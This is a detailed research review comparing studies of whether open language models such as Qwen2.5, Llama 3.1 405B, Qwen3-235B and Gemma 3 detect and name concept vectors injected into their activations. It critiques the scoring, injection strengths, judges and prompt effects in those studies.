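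But locating an injection may require less than Godet's term "introspection" implies. A reader of his localization post gave Qwen2.5 14B the same injections and asked which sentence was the most abstract. The model picked the injected sentence at least as often as it did when asked about injected thoughts. Many of the vectors ran from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract. Godet found that accuracy fell to chance when he asked which sentence the model preferred. The model's choice therefore depends on the question, but the model may be picking whichever sentence seems odd or different rather than recognizing an injected thought.

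Zou and colleagues addressed part of this concern by writing the concept words into the text instead of injecting them. Their models then rarely picked out the positions of those words, so an unexpected word alone isn't enough to make them choose a position. They also allowed "none" as an answer, which tests detection and location together. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right position out of ten in 44 per cent of injection trials on average and correctly answered "none" in 63 per cent of trials without an injection. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, it could still often locate an injection, picking the right position in 36 per cent of injection trials. But it was very poor at telling whether there was an injection at all, and correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without one.

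Gemma also located injections best at layer 18 but detected and named them best at layer 37. Godet's test forces the model to claim that it detected something, which bypasses the default "No" that post-training strengthens. The test could therefore compare base and instruct models fairly, because a base model's readiness to say "Yes" would not affect the result. Hahami's and Zou's groups tested only instruct models, so their results don't show whether the ability to locate an injection comes from pretraining or post-training.

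## Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters

In Godet's localization test, larger models were better at identifying which sentence contained an injected concept. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which has instruct models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, can help test whether size also improves a model's ability to detect and name a concept. Two independent projects ran the injection test on six of these models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and reached opposite conclusions. Both projects published their results as blog posts, without peer review.

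### Opposite results from the same six models

The open-introspection project ran 24,600 trials with four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean). It injected them at several layers and strengths, and its headline scores are averages over all of these. The question was whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing. The other study, *Same size, different mind*, ran 216 injection trials per model with six concepts, using one strength and one layer about 60 per cent of the way through each model.

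Both counted an injection trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice something and named the right concept. The open-introspection project's "net detection" is therefore net identification.

| Model | Open-introspection: net identification, points | *Same size*: notices and names | *Same size*: claims a thought | *Same size*: coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −34.8 | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
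| 1.5B | −12.8 | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3B | +28.4 | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7B | +31.3 | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14B | +41.1 | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
| 32B | −48.8 | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% |

The first project concluded that the ability grows with size and that post-training hides it in the 32B model. The second found no growth with size. Chance can't explain the difference. In the first project, the 14B model was the best of the six, noticing and naming the concept in 42.4 per cent of injection trials. The second project recorded no successes in 216 trials, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 1.4 per cent, and its 14B and 1.5B models were the least likely to claim an injected thought.

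### Refusals counted as false alarms

The 90-point fall from 14B to 32B is mostly an artefact of scoring. In 44 per cent of trials, the 32B model refused to go along with the question, typically by saying that as an AI it doesn't experience thoughts. The judge marked every refusal as a failure, which is reasonable in injection trials because the model didn't report the injection. In control trials, however, a failure counted as a false positive, even though a model that denies having thoughts hasn't claimed to notice an injected one.

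The project counted refusals as false positives, and they made up 64.4 percentage points of the 64.6 per cent false-positive rate at 32B. The model made false claims in only about 0.3 per cent of control trials.

The project noticed the problem and recalculated the score without refusals, which gave +20.0 points (20.8 per cent of the remaining injection trials minus 0.8 per cent of the remaining control trials). But excluding refusals introduces a bias of its own, because injection makes the model refuse less:

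| Injection strength | Refusals in injection trials | Refusals in matching control trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 65.9% |

At strength 8, the recalculated score compares all the injection trials with the third of control trials in which the model was willing to answer. Those willing answers may not be typical. Let q be the share of refused control trials in which the model would have claimed an injection if it had answered. Overall, 35.6 per cent of control trials remained after the exclusion, so if refused injection trials would have succeeded as often as the others, the score with no refusals would be

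20.8 − (0.356 · 0.8 + 0.644 · 100q)

This reaches zero when q is about 32 per cent, which is a plausible value. In a follow-up paper, *the introspection gap*, giving the 32B model a technical explanation of injection cut its refusals to 0.2 per cent, and the model then made false claims in 60.8 per cent of control trials. A different explanation also nearly eliminated refusals, but raised the score to +38.6. So we can't use the trials the model answered to infer what it would have said in those it refused.

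Keeping every trial and counting a refusal as a "No" is simpler and requires no guess about what the model might otherwise have done. The 32B model then scores 15.9 − 0.3, or about +16 points. The same correction applies to the smaller models, but the project gives only the overall refusal rate for most of them, so the table shows a range. The range assumes that refusals were at least as common in control trials as in injection trials, as they were at 32B.

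| Model | Published score | Score with refusals counted as "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −34.8 | −15 to +5 |
| 1.5B | −12.8 | about +14 |
| 3B | +28.4 | +32 to +34 |
| 7B | +31.3 | +34 to +38 |
| 14B | +41.1 | about +41 |
| 32B | −48.8 | about +16 |

The corrected scores still rise up to 14B and fall at 32B, but the fall is now about 25 points. Much of the apparent jump between 1.5B and 3B also disappears, because the 1.5B model had lost points for refusing.

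The project interprets the falling refusal rate as a sign that the injection overrides a trained habit of denial. That may be right, but the rate would also fall if the injection only made the model less confident in its usual answer.

### An injection too weak to notice

In the first run of *Same size, different mind*, no model correctly identified an injected concept, for a reason unrelated to the models' abilities. The zero score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, cast doubt on the result, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found signs of detection in that model. The result otherwise looked sound, since there were no false positives and the judge correctly passed an ideal answer written as a check.

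The author didn't want to adjust settings until a positive result turned up, so he or she first measured how much the injection changed the model's predictions. The measure was the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of the next token t with and without the injection. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Concept vectors produced a value of 0.012, against 0.009 for random vectors. At 0.012, no group of tokens can have gained or lost more than about 8 percentage points of probability. The vectors did favour the right words, since the ocean vector raised ocean-related tokens two to four times as much as a random one did, but the effect was too small to show up in what the model wrote.

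The mistake was in how the author scaled the injections. Lindsey's method adds a vector α times as long as the concept vector. The author instead set the length relative to the model's existing activations, using a value from an earlier experiment on changing a model's topic without garbling its text. If a concept vector has length 20 and the activations have length 100, Lindsey's α = 2 adds a vector of length 40, while using 5 per cent of the activations' length adds one of length 5, which is eight times weaker. The actual injections were roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's.

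For the second run, the author fixed α at 2 before looking at any detection results, which makes the later numbers more believable than if the author had searched for the best setting. The author also replaced the connection to the judge, because an outage had turned some grades in the first run into failures. The weak injection may therefore not have caused every missed success in that run.

Using the same α for every size still doesn't give every model an equivalent injection. At α = 2, the 32B model answered coherently in 94 per cent of trials, but the 0.5B model gave only about one coherent answer in 216 trials, so its score of zero doesn't measure introspection. The 1.5B model gave about 36 coherent answers, too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. The problem is worse across model families. Lederman and Mahowald used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and 7 to 10 for Llama.

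Strength 2 may also have been too low for the larger models. In the open-introspection project, the 32B instruct model did best at strengths of 4 to 5 and the Coder at 3, though the two projects' scales may not match exactly. A fairer comparison would set each model's strength before measuring detection, so that injection changes every model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Averaging over a fixed set of strengths, as the open-introspection project did, doesn't solve the problem, because the share of useful strengths in the set can differ greatly between models.

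### Noticing without naming at 32 billion

At the corrected strength, the 32B instruct model reported an injected thought in 47 per cent of injection trials and in none of the trials without an injection, but it never named the right concept. Its net detection score was +47 points, higher than Gemma 3 27B's +38, so the study does not show that introspection is absent at every size. The author says that the 32B model registers the disturbance but can't name it.

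That fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that large models report injections and then guess the wrong concept. But a shrinking yes–no logit difference could also produce this result, since 47 per cent is just under the 50 per cent maximum that shrinking alone can produce. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) likewise argue in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models because the injection biases the answer.

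The study's random vectors could have helped here, but the post reports only how often the model correctly identified a concept from them, which was bound to be zero because a random vector has no concept to name. It would be more useful to know how often the 32B model claimed to detect a thought when the vector was random. If that rate was also near 47 per cent, the model was responding to the size of the disturbance and not to the presence of a concept.

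The rate of claims doesn't rise steadily with size either. It drops from 31 per cent at 7B to 2 per cent at 14B, then peaks at 32B. This looks more like differences in how each model habitually answers than like a growing ability.

### How the grading could explain the disagreement

The 14B model scored 42 per cent in one study and zero in the other. The definition of a correct name is a more likely cause than injection strength or refusals, unless strength 2 was far too weak for this model. *building an llm judge* describes the open-introspection project's rule as awareness plus a semantic match. In one of its examples of a pass for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected something unusual that felt "very very big", but never mentioned water. Under a stricter rule, that answer would count as noticing the concept but not naming it.

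Loose matching matters most for "silence". The 3B, 7B and 14B models averaged +66.2 points on it, compared with +33.9 for fear, +21.3 for celebration and +16.8 for ocean. A model told to look for something odd may well describe quiet or absence when it finds nothing, and a lenient judge could accept that as naming silence. Excluding "silence" lowers the average from about +35 to +24. The 14B model scored +29.2 on eight new concepts, roughly what the 3B model had scored on the original four, so scores from different word lists can't be used to compare model sizes.

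The judge, GPT-5-nano, also suited some models better than others. The project calibrated it on 192 labelled answers, all from the 3B model. On a separate part of that set, it agreed with 88 per cent of the passes and 96 per cent of the failures. That agreement is quite good, but the 3B model seldom refused, so the calibration gave little warning of what would happen at 32B.

Detection also depends on when the injection starts. The 3B model noticed and named the concept in about 50 per cent of early injection trials, when the vector was present throughout the prompt, and in about 14 per cent of a later, small set, when it was present only while the model wrote its answer. Even 14 per cent is surprisingly close to the 20 per cent that Lindsey reported for Opus 4.1 at its best setting, especially as Opus 4.1 rarely succeeded without an explanation of injection. This seems more likely to reflect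 more lenient grading of the 3B model than an ability that rivals Opus 4.1's.

Both projects saved their models' answers, so they could easily check this by grading each other's. If the strict judge rejected most of the 14B model's successes, the two studies would mostly agree about naming, and it would remain unclear only whether noticing improves with model size.

### The same size with different training

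The open-introspection project tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to see whether refusals were hiding an ability in the ordinary instruct model. The Coder never refused. It noticed and named the concept in 59.7 per cent of injection trials and made false claims in 1.2 per cent of control trials, a net score of +58.5. On the eight new concepts it scored +72.5, compared with +18.6 for the ordinary 32B model with refusals excluded. Its lead was smallest on "debugging" and "security" and largest on "warmth" and "loneliness", so familiarity with programming words doesn't explain the lead.

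*Same size, different mind* found a difference in the same direction, but a tiny one: 5 correct identifications in 216 trials for the Coder and none for the ordinary model. If both models had the same true rate, the probability that all five successes would fall to the Coder is

(216/432) · (215/431) · (214/430) · (213/429) · (212/428) ≈ 0.031

Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to about 0.06. This is suggestive but weak support for the post's main claim that detection at this size depends on training. The calculation also treats the five successes as independent, but trials with the same concept tend to succeed or fail together, so all five could come from only one or two easy words.

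The post gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.8 per cent for the Coder, which is probably too narrow. These limits are exactly 1/72 and 2/72. The author ran the trials in three batches of 72, each with a different random seed, so the interval probably reflects only the variation between three batches with one, two and two successes. An exact interval for 5 successes in 216 trials runs from about 0.8 to 5.3 per cent.

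The post also wrongly describes the two models as identical except for post-training. According to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba continued the Coder's pretraining on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. Most of this stage used a mixture of 70 per cent code, 20 per cent ordinary text and 10 per cent mathematics. The Coder's post-training began with tens of millions of rough instruction examples, followed by millions of better ones, and then DPO with pairs chosen partly by running the code. The ordinary instruct model had its own SFT examples, about 150,000 preference pairs and a round of reinforcement learning, not described in the Coder's report, that rewarded harmlessness among other things.

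Any of these differences could matter. According to *the introspection gap*, the reinforcement learning may have taught the ordinary model to refuse, although the project hasn't tested this. The choice of SFT data may also matter. Hui and colleagues removed most instruction examples without code, so the Coder probably saw few conversations in which an assistant denied having thoughts.

But refusals can't explain the whole difference, and the Coder's lead depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt cited Anthropic's research and explained how injection works, the ordinary model rose to +38.6, while the Coder fell to −11.4 because it made false claims in 48 per cent of control trials. The ordinary model did better with three of the five prompts tested and averaged about +24 across all five, compared with +14 for the Coder, though the ordinary model's average excludes refusals. The 38-point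 gap with the default prompt therefore can't be a fixed difference in how well the two models detect injections. Training seems to have changed how they interpret the question and how readily they say "Yes", and perhaps also how sensitive they are to injections.

Neither project tested a true base model, although Alibaba has released base versions at every size. In the open-introspection posts, "32B-Base" means the ordinary 32B instruct model, as distinct from the Coder.

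### What else changes with size

Models in a size series such as Qwen2.5 share a developer and a general recipe, but they differ in more than the number of parameters. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the number of layers in each model, and Hui and colleagues give the widths of the Coder versions, which use the same architecture. Width is the number of values the residual stream holds for each token.

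| Model | Layers | Width | Layers left after an injection at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | about 10 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | about 11 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | about 14 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | about 11 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | about 19 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | about 26 |

The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model, so fewer layers remain to process an injection made at the same relative depth. The 14B and 32B models have the same width and differ mainly in depth. If detection requires one group of features to suppress another several layers later, as Macar and colleagues propose for Gemma, the number of layers after the injection could matter more than the number of parameters.

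The three smallest models also use the same set of vectors to read input tokens and to score possible output tokens, while the larger ones use separate sets. With shared vectors, injecting a vector close to a word's input direction may raise that word's score more directly. That would help a small model name the concept without helping it detect the injection.

The technical report describes one sequence of post-training (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning) and mentions no differences between the sizes in this table, but that doesn't show that the training data were identical. In the reinforcement learning stage, each model learns from eight of its own answers to each prompt, so a 0.5B and a 32B model learn from different text even when the prompts and rewards are the same. The 32B model might have learned to refuse questions about its thoughts simply because its refusals were more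 polished and earned higher rewards.

*The introspection gap* guesses instead that the 32B model's extra layers let it learn more elaborate patterns of refusal, but it also acknowledges that Alibaba may have used different safety data for that model. None of these explanations has direct evidence. A fall in general ability can be ruled out, because the base models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rise from 79.7 at 14B to 83.3 at 32B.

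Differences between families can also be larger than differences between sizes. The open-introspection project published a false positive rate of 5.5 per cent for the 3B Qwen model. Gemma 3 4B, which the project describes in *sae features arent causal*, detected 70 per cent of injections at one setting but had a false positive rate of 49 per cent. Plotting both models by size would show a large difference that has nothing to do with their size.

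### Families with published training stages

To separate the effects of size and post-training, researchers need models of different sizes that went through the same training stages. OLMo 3 includes such models at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Tülu 3 includes them at 8, 70 and 405 billion, with SFT, DPO and final checkpoints trained from Llama 3.1 base models. Tülu 3's training is closely but not exactly matched across sizes, because some of its preference pairs include answers from the model being trained, which differ by size.

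There are few injection results on these families. Macar and colleagues tested the stages of OLMo only at 32 billion parameters. *Introspection or entropy?* includes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, but its score is a difference in logits averaged over many layers, so we can't compare it with the 32B model's detection rates to determine the effect of size. Tülu 3 appears to have no published injection results.

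Repeating the OLMo experiment at 7 billion parameters would be a modest project. At 32 billion, net detection rose by 21 points between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The effect of size on that rise is

(DPO − SFT at 32B) − (DPO − SFT at 7B)

If the smaller model's results were as precise as the larger one's, this difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 10 points or more. The experiment would need to calibrate injection strength separately for each model size, and it should record the yes–no logit difference as well as the answers.

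## Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B

The Qwen2.5 experiments stopped at 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have, though Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a much larger open model, and two studies have tested its instruct version. One found no successes in 400 injection trials. In the other, Lederman and Mahowald report that the model does detect injections, as does Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The studies defined success differently, so both results could be right.

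### No successes in 400 trials

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* is a blog post by an independent researcher who had expected to find a weaker version of Claude's ability. The author used Lindsey's prompt and injected concepts at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, with strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. The concepts were love and writing in capitals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and a trial counted as a success only if the answer met four conditions:

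- the model said that it noticed an injection;
- it named the right concept;
- it did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept;
- it stayed coherent to the end.

No answer met all four criteria. The model made no false claims in 80 control trials. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and with more closely spaced strengths, produced no successes.

Weaker injections left Llama's answers coherent, but the concept didn't appear in them. Stronger ones made the model name the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as a long run of the word "caps". The shift from coherent text to nonsense came at a strength of about 11 for capitals and somewhat lower for love. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 can name the concept and still write sensibly, but the author found no strength at which Llama could do both.

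The author concludes, with low confidence, that the ability Lindsey measured comes from Anthropic's post-training of its largest models, probably from how it trains the assistant character. Of the three explanations of the Claude results, the author considers the general one falsified, which is that any large post-trained model can do this. When a reader suggested the loss of confidence described in *Introspection or entropy?* as an alternative explanation, the author replied that only Anthropic could run that study's mismatched-concept test on Claude.

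Gemma 3 27B, which Google trained, detected and named the injected concept in roughly a fifth of trials under similar grading rules. So even if Llama completely lacks the ability, Anthropic's training can't be the only way to produce it.

### What the 400 trials can rule out

The 400 trials are 20 for each combination of two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, only one of which was Lindsey's. If a model succeeds with probability r in each trial, the probability of no successes in n trials is

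(1 − r)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 20 trials. Pooling the two concepts gives 40 trials at each strength with Lindsey's prompt. A model with a 20 per cent success rate, like Opus 4.1's, would fail all 40 only about once in 7,500 sets of 40 trials, but one with a 5 per cent rate would do so 13 per cent of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that Llama doesn't match Opus 4.1 on these two concepts at these settings, but much weaker evidence against a small ability to detect them.

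The number of concepts matters more than the number of trials, because trials with the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, Gemma detected 258 of 500 concepts less than 32 per cent of the time, and it never detected 63 of them. The probability that two concepts drawn at random from that list would both come from the lower group is

(258/500) · (257/499) ≈ 0.27

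The strict score also requires the model to name the concept correctly, which makes failure even more likely. A model that succeeded 40 per cent of the time with half of all concepts and never with the rest would average 20 per cent, the same as Opus 4.1. But a study that chose two concepts at random would have a one-in-four chance of picking two on which the model always fails, and running more trials with them would not produce a success.

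The author picked concepts that had worked for Claude. But capital letters were one of the demonstrations that Lindsey describes as cherry-picked, and neither concept is on the list of 50 words behind his 20 per cent figure. Models also differ in which concepts they detect. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, while Gemma did best with vivid, concrete things. Gemma never detected "mirrors", which is on Lindsey's list, although one of its denials mentioned "the inherent limitations of self-perception".

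The largest open models also seem to differ from each other in which concepts they detect most often. Lederman and Mahowald list each model's ten most frequently detected concepts, out of 821. Qwen's include "effect", "winner" and "editor", and Llama's include "forest", "genius" and "coincidence". No word is on both lists. A concept that works well in tests of Claude may simply be a bad choice for testing Llama.

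### Strengths, layers and precision

| | Failed replication | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Strengths in Llama | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 | 7 to 10 in the main analysis |
| Layers | Four, all in the second half of the model | A range from early to late |
| What counts as success | Noticing, naming, doing so at once and staying coherent | Noticing, with naming scored separately |
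| Garbled answers | Failures | Excluded |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3 Haiku |

Both studies multiply a concept vector by the strength, but their scales may differ. For example, Lindsey's capitals vector, unlike his word vectors, is the difference between two prompts.

The two studies' strength scales may be fairly similar, since the text broke down at about the same point in both. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama's answers became almost entirely incoherent at strength 11, and the replication's capitals vector turned the text into nonsense at a similar strength. If the scales are similar, most of the replication's trials used unsuitable strengths. Lederman and Mahowald left strengths of 3 to 6 out of their main analysis because Llama detected fewer than 25 per cent of injections even at the best layer. Strengths 12, 15 and 18 are above the breakdown point. Only strength 10,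 used in 80 of the 400 trials, falls in the range that worked for Lederman and Mahowald. The replication also searched more closely around the breakdown point, which partly fills this gap, but only for the same two concepts.

The choice of injection layer may have worsened the results. Llama's coherence fell sharply when Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts late in the model at strengths of 7 to 10. The replication followed Lindsey in injecting about two thirds of the way through the model and did not test the first half. That was reasonable for a replication, but the best layer for Claude may not be the best for Llama.

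The author also ran Llama at 8-bit precision instead of the full 16-bit because the full model was too expensive to run. The coarser rounding could obscure a faint signal in the activations. It's unlikely to be the main cause of the failure, since the injected concepts clearly reached the output, but the author couldn't rule it out. Running the same trials at both precisions on a smaller Llama would be a cheap way to check.

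Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled answers, which raises their detection rates relative to the replication's. They kept an injection strength if at least 5 per cent of answers were coherent at every layer and detection reached 25 per cent at the best layer. Suppose that 40 per cent of answers are coherent at some setting and a quarter of those claim a detection. Excluding garbled answers gives a detection rate of 25 per cent, but only 10 per cent of all injection trials produce a coherent claim of detection. If one in ten of those claims also named the right concept, the strict success rate would be 1 per cent, and there would be about a two-thirds chance of seeing no successes in 40 trials.

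### Detecting an injection and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words. Qwen's detection rates were 30 to 60 per cent at the best settings. Llama detected at least 25 per cent at its best layer, but it needed stronger injections and responded less often overall. Neither model falsely reported an injection in control trials.

Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. In Qwen, "apple" made up more than 85 per cent of wrong guesses when the injection came early at strengths of 5 or 6. It was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent.

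Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something has happened but not what. They compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account, in which people report on their own mental processes by making plausible guesses. A tendency to guess "apple" would not establish that detection is content-agnostic, since a model could have some access to the concept and still report it badly. Two further experiments on Qwen are more informative.

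In one experiment, the researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the prompt and removed it before the answer began. Detection hardly changed. Correct mentions of the concept fell substantially when the injection was in the middle or late layers, but not when it was in the early layers. So Qwen can report noticing something without an injection during its answer, but it often needs the injection to continue in order to name the concept correctly. This partly answers Pearson-Vogel's objection that leaving the injection on during the answer makes the measurements noisy, at least for Qwen's claims of detection.

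The other experiment measured how far into an answer each guess appeared. Wrong guesses, including "apple", came after about 12 words. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at the earliest of four layers, and after about 43 when it was at the latest. A judge that read the answers one word at a time usually found the claim of detection first, then any wrong guess, then any correct one. In many answers, the first token determined whether the model claimed a detection.

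If the model recognised the concept when it noticed the injection, right and wrong guesses should appear at about the same point. The delay in correct guesses fits the idea that Qwen outputs "apple" by default unless the injection eventually pushes it towards something else. By the 43rd word, the active vector has also had plenty of time to influence the text, which the model can read. Some late correct guesses may therefore fail Lindsey's condition that the model must not learn about its state from its own output.

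The researchers also examined why the models guessed "apple" so often. Without an injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 96.9 per cent when asked to "Name a word". This could explain its guesses, because the prompt describes the injected thought as being about a specific word. Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01 per cent and preferred "Cloud", but after an injection it still guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4 also favoured "apple" when it made false claims. A general preference for the word can't be the whole explanation, and Lederman and Mahowald leave open whether the injection itself makes "apple" a more likely guess.

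### How much of the "Yes" is about injection?

When a model reports an injected concept without naming it, it is harder to tell whether the model detected the injection or was responding to a general disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked each model 20 unrelated questions while injecting the ten concepts it had detected most often, with 750 trials per question. The models still almost never answered "Yes" to most of the questions they normally answered "No". The exceptions were "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which Qwen answered "Yes" in 22.7 per cent of trials, and "Do snakes have eyelids?", which Llama answered "Yes" in 11.2 per cent.

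Without an injection, the models answered "Yes" to only a few questions. One was whether household fires can destroy diamonds. Under injection, Llama answered "Yes" to it in only 30.1 per cent of trials and Qwen in 51.5 per cent. These drops could come from a loss of confidence, but the researchers asked each question only once without an injection, so the models' answers may have varied even without one.

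Questions that resembled the injection prompt produced more false claims. The researchers told Qwen that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and asked whether he was doing so. Qwen always answered no when nothing had been injected into its own activations, but answered yes in up to 12 to 16 per cent of trials when a concept had been. The researchers also asked about impossible experiences, such as having hands or seeing the user's face, and Qwen claimed these less often than it claimed to detect an injected thought.

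Lederman and Mahowald treat the gap between these rates and the 30 to 60 per cent for injected thoughts as evidence for genuine detection. That is reasonable, but part of the gap may exist because Qwen is more confident in its "No" about the cow to begin with.

A third-person test casts more doubt on the claim that these models report on themselves. The researchers showed a model a transcript of the experiment with another AI and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into that AI. The transcript contained no clue, but the researchers injected a concept into the model reading it. At many layers, the models reported an injection in the other AI about as often as they had reported one in themselves.

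At early layers, the models claimed injections more often when asked about themselves than when given a third-person prompt. An earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. But the third-person prompt was much longer, and when Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen a similarly long prompt about itself, its detection rate at early layers fell too. A shorter third-person prompt left a gap at many layers, though it used an unfamiliar conversation format. They are now less confident in their earlier interpretation.

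The models might still detect that something is unusual, but attribute it to whichever injection the question mentions, whether in the model itself, another AI or (less often) a cow. They would then be detecting an anomaly without recognising it as their own. Singh and colleagues reached a similar view of smaller models, which reported injections when only the prompt was misleading.

### Qwen and Gemma with different prompts

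Macar and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B with the same prompts, which makes theirs the most direct comparison between a very large open model and a smaller one. They injected concepts at strength 4 in both models, at layer 75 in Qwen and layer 37 in Gemma.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Both detect injections without false positives; Qwen detects more |
| If it detects nothing, the model may discuss any concept | The same |
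| The model should be cautious, because only 20% of trials have an injection (in fact 50% do) | The same |
| The answer must follow a rigid format that begins with "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No" | Detection falls sharply in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Injected thoughts may feel like strong associations, or like words on the tip of the tongue | More false positives and fewer detections in both |
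| The prompt doesn't mention injection and asks whether anything is unusual | More false positives and fewer detections in both |

The researchers say Qwen's success with the rigid format fits the idea that introspection is more robust in larger models. This result is useful because a short fixed answer leaves the model little room to pick up clues from its own writing. The result also fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Qwen often commits to an answer with its first token.

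Gemma may depend more on the words it generates before its answer. With "chocolate" injected, for example, it began, "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." The rigid format removes those opening words, so Gemma can't use a strange opening as a sign of injection. If that is why detection fell, some of Gemma's apparent detections in the usual format may rely on its own output. Alternatively, the format may make Gemma's default "No" more likely without affecting its response to the injection. Recording the yes–no logit difference just after "Detection:" would help distinguish these explanations, because it would show whether injection still moved Gemma towards "Yes".

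The two studies of Qwen also differ on the layers at which it detects injections. Macar's group found high detection at layer 75. Lederman and Mahowald's test of brief and continuous injections found 2 to 4 per cent detection at about the same depth, with the best results in early layers. The groups used different judges, concepts and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. Whatever the cause, detection rates for the same model can vary so much between studies that differences between models need careful interpretation.

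### Size is only one of the differences

Qwen3-235B has more total parameters than Gemma (235 billion against 27 billion) but fewer active ones, so its lead over Gemma is not clearly an effect of size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. About 22 billion parameters are active at a time.

| Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Detection rate at favourable settings |
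|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 38% of all injection trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 30 to 60% of coherent answers |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | At least 25% of coherent answers |

Llama has the most parameters by either count, yet Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen responded more often. The table can't provide a precise ranking of the models, because the Llama figure is a lower limit and the Gemma figure would be higher if Macar's group had excluded garbled answers. It doesn't support a simple rule that more parameters mean more detection.

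Each model also comes from a different developer, with its own pretraining data and post-training. Meta released Llama 3.1 well before Alibaba released Qwen3, so Qwen's advantage could come from newer training methods. Macar's group found that Gemma performed best on this test among open models of similar size, so beating it is somewhat more impressive than beating an average 27-billion-parameter model. But comparing one Qwen with one Gemma still can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them.

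The evidence within the Llama 3.1 family is slightly better. Hahami and colleagues found no sign of detection in the 8-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no answers, Singh and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model passed the ordinary test, and Lederman and Mahowald found detection at 405 billion. These results fit the idea that size helps, but three groups produced them with different prompts, injection settings and measures, and the 8-billion-parameter model could still identify which sentence contained an injection. To establish a trend, one group would need to test all three models with the same concepts, after setting each model's injection strength on unrelated text.

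## What better prompts and brief training bring out

A model that fails the injection test may have no usable information about the injection, or it may have the information and still answer "No". Changing the prompt or training the model a little can help tell these cases apart. Researchers have tried both on open models, and the gains were often larger than the differences between models of different sizes.

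### Removing the injection before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the programming model that also did well in the open-introspection project. For each token, a language model stores intermediate results at every layer in a key–value cache, which its attention layers can read when it processes later tokens. An injection can leave a trace in this cache that remains after the injection ends.

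Each trial had four steps:

1. The experimenters explained the test in a first message and scripted the model's reply.
2. While the model processed this exchange, they added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64.
3. They removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They wrote "The answer is" as the start of its reply and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

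The text is the same with and without an injection, and the model wrote none of it, so the model's own output can't provide clues. The experimenters used nine concepts, including cats, love and programming, and made ten versions of each vector.

Given a plain explanation of the test, the model had a 0.2 per cent probability of answering "yes" without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. Detecting that difference reliably by counting answers would take about 39,000 answers with an injection and as many without, so the researchers read the probabilities directly. In a blog post about the paper, the same researchers (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) argue that even a tiny shift is informative if it occurs only when an injection is present. That is true in principle, but almost any disturbance could cause a shift this small.

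Pearson-Vogel reported detection in this model in an earlier post, *Small models can introspect, too* (2025). According to Macar and colleagues' summary of the post, the yes–no logit difference depended largely on how the prompt described the test.

### A signal that fades in the last layers

To see what happens inside the model, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes the activations at an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, turning them into word scores. These scores give a rough guide to which word the model favours at that point.

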